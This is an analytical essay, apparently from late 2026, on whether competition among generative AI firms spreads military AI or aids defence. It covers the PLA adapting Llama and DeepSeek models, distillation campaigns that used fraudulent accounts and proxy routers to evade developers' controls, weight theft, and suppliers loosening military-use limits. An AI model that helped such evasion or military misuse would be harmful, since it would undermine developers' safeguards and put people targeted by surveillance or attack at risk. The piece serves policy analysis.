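# Does competition in generative AI spread military AI, or strengthen defence?

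## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or actions using patterns learned from large amounts of data. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, several Chinese companies and a changing set of smaller ones compete to sell it. Armed forces are testing and using it, and security researchers disagree about how competition between the companies affects the risk of war. Some argue that it spreads military AI and makes war or escalation more likely. Others argue that it produces defensive technology sooner and leaves countries more secure.

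Each view is a causal claim with several steps, and could be right about one step and wrong about another.

### Two chains of cause and effect

The argument about spread runs as follows:

1. Competition makes capable models cheaper and puts them in more hands. Anyone who claims this has to separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of better chips and algorithms, which would cut costs for a monopolist as well.
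2. More armed forces therefore have AI that is useful to them. The evidence here has to concern forces that lacked the capability before, and it has to show a change in what they can do. Buying access to a chatbot is easy.
3. The world becomes less stable. Wider possession has to give somebody a reason to arm, to strike first or to escalate faster than they otherwise would.

Hickey (2024), writing from OpenAI, explains in *The GPT Dilemma* how possessing AI could lead to instability. (GPT here means "general-purpose technology", like electricity.) A company's civilian model costs little to convert to military work, so a state that watches a rival adopt AI across its economy cannot easily tell whether the purpose is civilian or military, and may prepare for the worst. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from actual wars. It argues that military AI developed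 in smaller conflicts spreads to other states and to armed groups, and that the demand it creates speeds up arms racing between the great powers.

The argument about defence begins at the same place and goes elsewhere:

1. Companies with rivals invent faster than a few comfortable ones would.
2. Some of what they invent helps defenders more than attackers, or at least reaches defenders first.
3. Defenders put it to use in time, and security improves. Whose security is a real question, since a state can protect itself in ways that make its neighbours feel less safe and lead them to arm. Theorists call this the security dilemma.

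CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the United States would benefit from a "contestable" AI market, meaning one that newcomers can enter easily enough to keep established firms under pressure. CSET argued that such a market would drive innovation. Its second argument, which doesn't depend on faster innovation, was that a contestable market would keep the American AI industry varied, rather than a "digital monoculture" that a single economic or technological shock could hit all at once.

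Most research tests one link in a chain, and very little tests a whole chain. Hickey argued carefully that cheap conversion can lead states to misread each other's intentions, but assumed that conversion is cheap and did not measure any state's misperception. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* covers the later steps of the argument about spread, but it starts from combat rather than competition between software vendors. On the defensive side, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws without human help. This is decent evidence that a new model gave defenders a better tool, but a count of disclosures can't show whether competition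 brought the model about any sooner, or whether users installed the repairs before attackers struck.

Both chains can operate at once. The same model can help a ministry protect its networks and help a hostile army plan a raid. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large each effect is and when it occurs.

### The vocabulary

The US Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* uses "generative AI" for systems that make synthetic text, images, audio, video and code. These systems are built on large *foundation models*, which developers train once on huge datasets and then adapt to many tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose AI" for much the same thing in the *International AI Safety Report*, and stress the variety of tasks it can perform.

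A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so the label soon passes to newer models. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, the best model in the world in March 2023, a score of about 126 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The smallest version of the flagship that OpenAI released in August 2025 scores about 141. A law or treaty that restricts "frontier models" therefore covers different models from one year to the next.

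Anyone can download an *open-weight model*'s parameters, the numbers that training produces. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines, modify it and remove its restrictions, and the developer cannot cut off their access. Users of a closed model reach it through the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse them access.

*Dual use* means usable for both civilian and military purposes. Almost all AI fits this definition. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that governments around the world have recognised military analogues for many commercial applications. Hickey therefore borrowed two more precise concepts from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell civilian use of a technology from military use. *Integration* is how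 widely and deeply both sectors have built the technology into their work. Outsiders find a technology hardest to monitor when distinguishability is low and integration is high, and Hickey put foundation models in this category. For example, a language model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports, and one tuned for commercial logistics can plan military supply.

*Proliferation* is the spread of a military capability to states or groups that did not have it. If a hundred armies download a model but only three learn to fight better with it, the capability has spread to those three.

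*Stability* has more than one sense in this literature. Crisis stability holds when neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, it suffers if leaders believe that AI favours the attacker, because each side then fears that it will lose the advantage by waiting. An arms race is a slower kind of instability, and evidence of one does not by itself show that either side is closer to attacking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes part of the danger of arms races to governments lacking verified information about a competitor's AI, which may lead them to race against what they imagine it can do and cut corners on safety.

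### Two kinds of military AI

Militaries use generative models for what is broadly staff work. Hickey reports that by 2024 states were trying them out for uses including intelligence and surveillance, support for command decisions, planning and strategy, research, disinformation and offensive cyber operations. Two commercial systems, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP, were being tested for battlefield assessment and planning. In cyber operations, the use of AI has gone beyond trials. Bengio and colleagues report, from AI companies' own security analyses, that groups associated with states use AI tools to assist such operations.

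The software that lets a drone or missile recognise a vehicle is usually a small, narrow program rather than a generative model. It is trained on images of targets and runs on a chip inside the weapon. Armies had such programs before chatbots existed, and price competition between OpenAI and Google does little to make them cheaper.

People on both sides of the dispute nonetheless use evidence about one kind of AI to argue about the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* observes that forces in Ukraine are proving AI-enabled capabilities in combat and that these have since spread beyond Ukraine. This is good evidence that battlefield AI spreads, but to the extent that what spread was drones with narrow recognition software, it is weak evidence about competition in generative AI. The reverse mistake is to treat a language model's success at repairing software as a sign that AI will also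 stop drones. The two kinds do overlap in places. Hickey's list also includes target recognition, and Hickey expected that foundation models might one day manage autonomous weapons from a command centre.

### Four things that "more competition" can mean

"Competition in generative AI" can refer to more companies at the frontier, lower prices, easier entry for newcomers, or the open release of model weights. These often occur together, but ten companies could compete at the frontier without any of them releasing its weights.

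Lower prices, open release and additional frontier developers also matter to different buyers. A rich defence ministry can pay almost any price per query, so lower prices matter most to poor states and armed groups, and for bulk work such as reading every intercepted message. Open release matters most to buyers the companies would turn away. Additional frontier developers give a ministry an alternative if one supplier refuses.

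**Number of developers.** The leading model changes often, but only three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have held the lead in Epoch AI's table of record-setters. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, and no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. Epoch's table, which runs to the summer of 2026, also shows 17 changes after GPT-4. In eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another, and the other nine moved the lead between companies. Globaia, working from Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories, apparently over a longer period, since its frontier stands at 174 and the highest record in Epoch's table is 162.

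So three American companies are competing for the lead, and a larger, partly Chinese group is just behind them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157 in the same table, slightly below the record OpenAI had set in March. The Congressional Research Service judged that the scale of investment by several companies may suggest a "competitive, albeit small" market.

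**Prices.** Estimates of the price of a fixed level of AI performance all show a steep fall, but they differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using data on the cost of running standard tests, puts the fall at 5 to 10 times a year. A later Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman found a fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13 times a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports an example from that study: a score on doctoral-level science questions that cost $0.30 per question in January 2025 cost $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Epoch had earlier estimated a fall of 40 times a year for GPT-4's level on science questions, and a range of 9 to 900 times a year across performance milestones. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index for a fall of over 280 times in about two years at GPT-3.5's level, or roughly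 17 times a year.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers priced different things. The two highest figures use the price per token, the fragment of text by which companies bill. Emberson and Roodman also counted the tokens a model uses to reach its answer, and newer models that reason at length use many. For a military buyer, the relevant cost is that of a finished answer, which favours the lower estimates, though even those are enormous. They also assume that the customer always switches to the cheapest adequate model, which armed forces are unlikely to do because their procurement is slow. In addition, developers may tune models to the tests, which would inflate their scores.

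Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the fall in prices is due to competition. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall to a combination of economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI reads it as a sign of both a more competitive market and large gains in efficiency. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new capability drops by about 66% a quarter when it first appears and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggested that a new capability earns a scarcity premium until rivals catch up, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* recounts, but they did not test this explanation. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within the same six weeks, which looks like rivalry. But if efficiency accounts for most of the fall, a less competitive market would slow the spread of cheap models by less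 than the argument that competition spreads military AI implies.

**Entry** is getting harder at the frontier. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research cited by Hindustan Times. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of around $390 million for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, excluding data and staff. Newcomers still enter below the frontier. Thinking Machines, a young American company, released its first Inkling models in July 2026 at about the level OpenAI had reached the previous August, and Artificial Analysis (2026) records a small open-weight successor in November.

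**Open release.** Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task and date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of around three months in October 2025 and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The cyber estimate is more useful for security, but even six months is a short time for a government to patch its computers.

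### Companies and states

Competition between firms is for customers and revenue, whereas rivalry between states is over power and safety and would continue even if a single company supplied each side. People confuse the two because each drives the other, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an example of both effects.

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China in its national interest. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that Nvidia's chips and these controls together give the US about ten times China's computing power and a lead of roughly seven months in models. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, complained in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money. Rivalry between states was limiting how his firm could compete. DeepSeek then claimed to have trained a strong model on just 2,048 chips. Analysts doubted that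 its cost figures were complete, but the Congressional Research Service notes that such claims may raise questions about American leadership in AI. A company's product had become a matter of national standing, and some members of Congress now consider promoting domestic competition as a way to stay ahead of other countries.

CSET's case for a contestable market rests partly on the same fear, that a complacent American industry would lose ground to China. Transformer values the lead because even a few months give the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before a dangerous capability spreads. These two aims can conflict, because having more developers and more open releases may speed up innovation but may also shorten the time when only defenders have the new tool.

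## How do commercial models reach foreign armed forces?

An armed force can download a foreign company's model if the company has published the weights, pay for access like any other customer, train its own model on the foreign model's outputs, or steal the weights. Competition encourages companies to publish weights and makes paid access and copying through outputs harder to police. Its effect on theft is much less clear.

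### Open release

The company with the best model can charge for it, but one several places behind often can't charge much and may do better by giving its weights away, because developers who download them build products around them and publish improved versions. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption speeds up improvement, which brings further adoption. Alibaba's Qwen models have the most derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with over 100,000.

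Companies release models openly partly because of rivalry, but USCC also treats open release as part of a Chinese strategy for leadership in AI. A government could pursue that strategy in a less competitive market. Still, a company without rivals would lose revenue by publishing its best model and gain few new users.

An army that downloads a model can train it on secret documents within an isolated network, and the developer can't take the model back. The army still needs chips, data and engineers, and it gets later versions only if the developer publishes those too. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, forbade military use, but Meta had no way to enforce this on a copy running in someone else's laboratory.

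The best-known example is ChatBIT, which researchers at the Academy of Military Science, a research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described in 2024. They built it from Llama 13B, a model that Meta had introduced in early 2023. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) explains that they tuned it for military dialogue and for gathering intelligence from public sources. Press reports in November 2024 put the military material at roughly 100,000 dialogue records. Even at a thousand tokens per record, that would have been only a ten-thousandth of the trillion tokens in Llama's original training data. This is enough to change a model's vocabulary and manner, but probably not to add much reasoning ability.

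In Cheung's account, the often-repeated figure of about 90% of GPT-4's performance belongs to Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, and not to ChatBIT. Cheung reports that ChatBIT outscored Vicuna-13B on two measures, BLEU and ROUGE. These compare a model's wording with reference answers, so they don't measure whether an intelligence assessment is right. The press reports noted that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance or said whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

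ChatBIT is outdated, since anyone can now download far better models. But it showed that a military laboratory could ignore the licence on an American company's model and adapt it without obstacle.

Adapting a model also takes little computing power. Cheung reports that Chinese researchers rely heavily on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Engineers leave a weight matrix W unchanged and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. A matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, the typical size in Llama 13B, has about 26 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have about 82,000 entries, or 0.3% as many, which a laboratory with a few chips can train.

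Other Chinese defence researchers used Llama for work closer to combat. Engineers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, had Llama 2 choose the settings for jamming an enemy radar while a separate program made the split-second adjustments. In simulation, this raised their score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31%. The gain may not carry over to an aircraft, but it shows that a general language model can help with electronic warfare as well as paperwork.

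### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

In 2025 the PLA's attention moved to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before answering, in January 2025. By February, military procurement notices mentioned the company. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) counted over 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defence industry procurement documents by late May, though some were repeat references to the same document. There were significantly fewer references to other Chinese models such as Qwen. In October 2025 Reuters also found more mentions of DeepSeek, which appeared in a dozen of that year's PLA tenders, while Qwen appeared in one.

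In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of notices over six months calling for DeepSeek-based tools. They acknowledge that military AI accounts for relatively few notices on a platform that carries around 25,000 a day.

The most specific examples come from *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, two CSET researchers who have analysed thousands of the PLA's AI-related documents. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range (a closed network for practising attack and defence) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In other notices, the PLA sought DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned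 vehicles and for propaganda.

One request suggests that these systems can combine Chinese and American work. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama retrained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so the laboratory was probably asking for a model built on an American company's weights.

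Procurement notices, such as those in CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, are evidence of what a buyer wants. McFaul and Bresnick warn that public documents do not allow comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. Suppliers' claims need even more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this claim or establish whether suppliers had built all the products in the documents. Norinco, a state arms maker, did publicly unveil at least one, the DeepSeek-powered P60 vehicle, which it said could carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour.

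Sun (2026), in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push*, reasonably concludes that the volume of procurement is a poor measure of capability. For example, Shanxi 100 Trust, a contractor with 266 employees, won some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents.

Patents can mislead in a similar way, because a model's name in a patent is weak evidence that the inventors ran it. Haver describes a PLA application from September 2024 for a system that summarises intelligence from public sources. The application refers to using ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Llama and several Chinese models, along with Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow from Google DeepMind. Google never released the last three to the public, so at least part of the list must be there to make the patent broad.

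The PLA also has sceptics. Cheung and Lau cite experts at its Artillery and Air Defence Academy who consider R1 too large for small autonomous platforms in the field. Chinese researchers found a more compact variant of V3 easier to deploy, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes that evaluated DeepSeek's models reported erratic response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a network under stress, and tests with too few samples to support firm conclusions. Some analysts fear that open-source components will expose code, leak data or let an enemy tamper with the system. According to Haver, even ChatBIT's developers wrote that current language models are unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence because their output contains too many fabrications.

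This record is less direct evidence that competition spreads military AI than it seems. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and under Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology into the armed forces, the PLA could have used its models even if DeepSeek had never published them. Publication mainly sped up military use and opened the work to more contractors. Sun argues that when the model is free, suppliers compete on how quickly they can adapt and deliver it, which favours small private firms. He cites a CSET study in which nearly three-quarters of 338 winners of AI-related PLA contracts were nontraditional vendors with no reported state ownership.

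The Llama projects, and contractors that combine models from several countries, are better evidence that open release spreads models across borders. DataExa, a Xiamen company that supplies the PLA, built its "Tianji" military model on a platform that included Llama, the Chinese model ChatGLM, and BLOOM, which was developed by an international research collaboration called BigScience. DataExa has also adapted agent software. According to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, in March 2026 it launched MilClaw, a military version of the autonomous AI agent OpenClaw.

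### The case for publishing weights anyway

Defence companies in democracies want open models for the same reasons 100 Trust does. A small firm that writes software for a NATO army needs a capable model that it can run on a classified network, adapt without asking permission and keep if the supplier changes its terms. The Pentagon is a large enough customer to get a developer of closed models to install one on secure machines, but a start-up or small ally may not be. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, within days of the press reports on ChatBIT.

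If restrictions stopped American companies from publishing weights, developers in other countries, including some who work for friendly armed forces, could still turn to Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek. The PLA would lose little, because it now mostly requests Chinese models.

This is a good argument against restricting models that Chinese companies already match. It is weaker for a model well ahead of any free one, because publishing that model gives an adversary something it could not otherwise download until open models caught up months later. Allied firms would benefit too, but a laboratory in Changsha could run and modify the model as freely as a small contractor in Estonia could.

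### Paid access

A customer who pays for access to a company's models can use the best one it sells without needing advanced chips. But the company may log the customer's questions and can close the account, and both are serious drawbacks for secret military work.

Chinese military institutes have nonetheless shown interest in OpenAI's technology. Haver found a June 2024 patent application in which the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute discussed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface to fine-tune a model that would turn internet reports into datasets for strategic analysis. Two months later, a research institute of China's state shipbuilder sought a document-processing tool that would work with an "OpenAI interface". The US government had restricted exports to that institute in December 2020.

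The clearest evidence about Russia and Iran concerns hackers. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed accounts used by groups tied to Russian military intelligence and to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Russian group had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and surveillance. Such disclosures confirm that developers can withdraw paid access once they discover misuse, but are little help in estimating how many users remain undetected.

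Public evidence that Russia, Iran or smaller states use commercial generative models on the battlefield is much thinner than the Chinese record, partly because the PLA publishes so many tenders. Smaller states may also be more likely to buy a finished product from a contractor than to adapt a model themselves. The Chinese company TRS says it adopted a DeepSeek model as the foundation for its own in April 2024, and that several defence bodies use its model for open-source intelligence. Haver reports that TRS is also trying to sell intelligence services in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Latin America through a Hong Kong subsidiary. Smaller states could get such tools this way, although Haver names no foreign armed force that has bought them.

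Competition makes paid access harder to control because a customer banned by one company can try another. Resellers that offer many companies' models through one account make control harder still, since the developer may not know who the reseller's customers are. A monopolist could apply a single list of banned users, although resellers could hide customers from it too.

### Distillation

In distillation, engineers send many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, collect its answers and train a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. If the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of use forbid it.

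Whoever distils a commercial model, by training another model on its outputs, ends up with weights they control. They need a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, and their model gains only the abilities that their prompts drew out of the original. The original's developer can close the accounts they used but can't undo the training. Competition gives companies that are behind a strong reason to distil, and makes the leaders reluctant to deter legitimate customers with heavy checks.

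On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accusing DeepSeek of "free-riding" on American laboratories. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter's description of third-party routers that disguise where requests come from, and of pipelines that combine distillation with data cleaning and further training. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), proxy services allegedly resold access to Claude and spread the requests over many accounts and cloud providers, so that blocking a few accounts achieved little.

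Anthropic then accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of, from 22 April to 5 June (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

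Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic relied on its own account records. The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used, and they name GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025". But R1 came out in early 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the discrepancy still makes it hard to tell which American abilities went into which Chinese model.

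It is plausible that Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models on a large scale, because several American companies have separately alleged it. It is harder to accept that this practice, known as distillation, is the core of Chinese development. USCC credits Chinese laboratories with advances in architecture and training that are now standard across the industry, and the laboratories can't have copied those from an American chatbot's answers.

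None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account. After the American warnings in September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI companies, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Western critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who said that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books for training, according to Fortune. The critics have a fair point about who is entitled to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the distillation happened or what the student models gained.

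Distillation matters for military AI because the PLA uses some of the resulting models. McFaul and Bresnick point out that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories reportedly distilled American models and that the PLA is procuring the results. But the agencies' list of what DeepSeek took from American models is mostly civilian: legal work, question answering, and creative and occupational writing. The list also includes "agentic functions", the ability to carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, which has more obvious military uses. Nobody has published a comparison of a military system built on a distilled model with one built on a model trained without American outputs, so the size of the military benefit is unknown.

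Developers may not be able to close this route even if they catch every fraudulent account. Martindale reports that laboratories can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. If those conversations were legitimate, the developer would have no suspicious pattern to detect.

### Theft of weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets what an open release would have provided, plus any abilities the company withholds from ordinary users. The thief still needs enough chips to run a very large model and does not receive later versions. The developer can't take the weights back and may not know they were stolen.

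The 2026 allegations concern model outputs rather than stolen weights, so the argument about theft rests mainly on incentives. More frontier developers mean more places to steal from, and a company hurrying to release its next model may neglect security. But weights are worth less to a thief when a free model is only months behind. A monopolist would be easier for a government to guard, but its weights would be more valuable to steal. There is no good evidence about which of these opposing effects is larger.

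### Personal data and targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that debates about open release and theft overlook what a model has learned about people, because they assume that the dangerous thing to control is the model's weights. Their paper concerns military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models could expose personal data to an adversary. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text and images, which often include personal information scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. This information is also valuable for surveillance and for compiling lists of targets. An adversary with ordinary access to a model might recover some of it by testing whether a particular record was in the training data or by prompting the model to reproduce what it memorised.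 Known methods for making a model "unlearn" data are unreliable and can even expose the data they were supposed to remove. They conclude that keeping the weights secret does not solve the problem, and they want policymakers to consider removing personal data from commercial training sets and separating military AI from commercial models.

They also criticise limits on computing power. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that almost no model reached at the time. ChatBIT, which was adapted from Llama 13B, supports their criticism. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Llama 13B, with 13 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, took about 8 × 10²² operations. That is less than a thousandth of the threshold, but military researchers considered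 the model good enough to adapt for intelligence work. The distillation campaigns of 2026, if they happened as alleged, support the warning that abilities can leak while the weights stay secret. But distillation takes many queries and produces an imperfect copy, so keeping the weights secret still has some value.

The evidence that personal data inside commercial models helps anyone find targets is much weaker. The gravest cases that Khlaaf and colleagues discuss are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel has used in Gaza. They link these systems, which depended on personal data, to a large civilian death toll, but acknowledge that none is a foundation model. Their examples with foundation models are mostly sales pitches. Microsoft suggested to the US military that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E could help its computers see the battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised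 software that writes targeting reports from public sources.

Their one demonstration with personal data used smart glasses. A commercial face-recognition service matched a stranger's face to web pages, and a language model read the pages and inferred the person's name and job. This is alarming, but the face search and the web supplied the personal information, and the model only read it.

Chinese documents suggest the same division of labour. Haver describes a patent granted to a Norinco research institute in May 2025 for a military model based on ChatGLM. The inventors proposed to train it on intercepted signals, reports from human agents, maps, technical data and public sources, including information about people's relationships and social networks. Almost all of such a system's value for targeting would come from intelligence the military had collected itself. The PLA's official newspaper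 published an article in August 2024 arguing that large models can't replace up-to-date intelligence because they can only draw on their training data. A targeting officer may learn from old posts where a person works, but also needs to know where that person is now.

Khlaaf and colleagues are right that limits on weights and computing power can miss models useful for surveillance, but they infer, rather than demonstrate, that personal data memorised by models is useful for targeting. Removing that data from commercial training sets would be worthwhile for privacy, but it would not stop an army from loading its own surveillance files into a downloaded model.

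## Does rivalry between suppliers weaken limits on military use?

An armed force that downloads or copies a model can ignore its developer's wishes, but one that buys access under contract has to accept the developer's terms, persuade the developer to drop them or buy elsewhere. A developer's refusal therefore restricts the customer only if nobody else sells a close substitute. Each capable rival makes refusing less effective and more likely to lose the developer business.

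### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a defence ministry gets 60 units of benefit from the uses of a model that its developer accepts, and another 40 from uses that the developer forbids. Without a model, the ministry gets nothing. The developer earns 10 from the contract. It counts a loss of 6 if the forbidden uses happen with any supplier's model, and a further loss of 2 if they happen with its own.

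With one supplier, the ministry has to choose between 60 and nothing, so it accepts the limits. The developer keeps its 10 and the forbidden uses don't happen. Giving way would leave the developer with 10 − 6 − 2 = 2, so refusing is better by 8.

Now suppose the developer has two rivals with equally good models, at least one of which will accept any use. Switching supplier lowers the ministry's payoff by 15. If the developer refuses, the ministry would get 60 by staying and 100 − 15 = 85 by switching, so it switches. The developer loses the contract and the forbidden uses happen anyway, which leaves it at −6. If it gives way, the ministry has no reason to switch and the developer gets 2, so refusing is now worse by 8.

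| | Developer keeps its limits | Developer drops its limits |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Ministry 60, developer 10 | Ministry 100, developer 2 |
| Three suppliers, at least one willing | Ministry 85, developer −6 | Ministry 100, developer 2 |

The number of rivals matters here only because it affects whether any of them is willing to break ranks. If all three developers shared the same objections and held firm, each would have a one-in-three chance of a contract worth 10, or 3.3 on average. Breaking ranks would be worth only 2 to it, so the limits would hold. A developer with no objections would break ranks for the full 10. If each developer has an independent 30% chance of having no objections, the ministry's chance of finding one that doesn't object is 30% with one supplier and about 66% (1 − 0.7³) with three.

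If switching suppliers cost more than 40, the ministry would accept the limits even if a rival were willing to supply it without them. With an open-weight model, no supplier can refuse the ministry. If a slightly worse free model were worth 80 to the ministry and cost 15 to install, the ministry would get 65, so even a lone commercial supplier could not make it settle for 60.

Rival suppliers also make a ministry's threat to ban a company more believable. A ministry loses 60 by banning its only supplier, so that supplier can refuse its demands and expect the ministry to back down. When another company is willing to accept those demands, the ministry gains 25 by switching and can punish the company that refused without losing by it.

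The example leaves out at least two things. A developer may win customers and staff by refusing, and a government can use legal powers even against a company with no rivals. Both mattered in the United States.

### From general bans to short lists of exceptions

Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024, and in 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts the changes at OpenAI and Google.

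Anthropic, which later refused the Pentagon's terms, entered this market early. In June 2024 it said it was the first company to deploy frontier models on classified government networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho for the Congressional Research Service. Its dispute with the Pentagon was over two particular uses, and it did not object to military work in general.

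The order of events fits two explanations equally well. Companies may have relaxed their rules because competitors were winning military business or, more simply, because the Pentagon began to offer substantial money and they all responded to the same customer. Nobody has established how much each contributed.

### Four contracts and one demand

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. All four companies agreed to brief officials on their models, take part in tabletop exercises and build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

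The four contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by The Intercept, sees this as a reason to doubt the firm limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The wording is weak evidence, because "autonomous systems" could include a supply drone or a software agent. According to Lawfare, Anthropic says that fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance were never among the uses in its Pentagon contracts.

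At the start of 2026, four companies had Pentagon contracts, but the department's most sensitive work depended on one. Anthropic stated that Claude was the only frontier model on the department's classified systems, a claim that the Congressional Research Service (2026) quoted in March. The other three companies could have replaced Anthropic, with some difficulty.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued an AI strategy memo that made "any lawful use" the department's standard. By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing all four companies to accept "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

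Anthropic asked for two exceptions, barring Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, and in mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho quote its statement that today's frontier models are not "reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that better models might one day remove. Its objection to mass domestic surveillance would remain however good the models became, because it called such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

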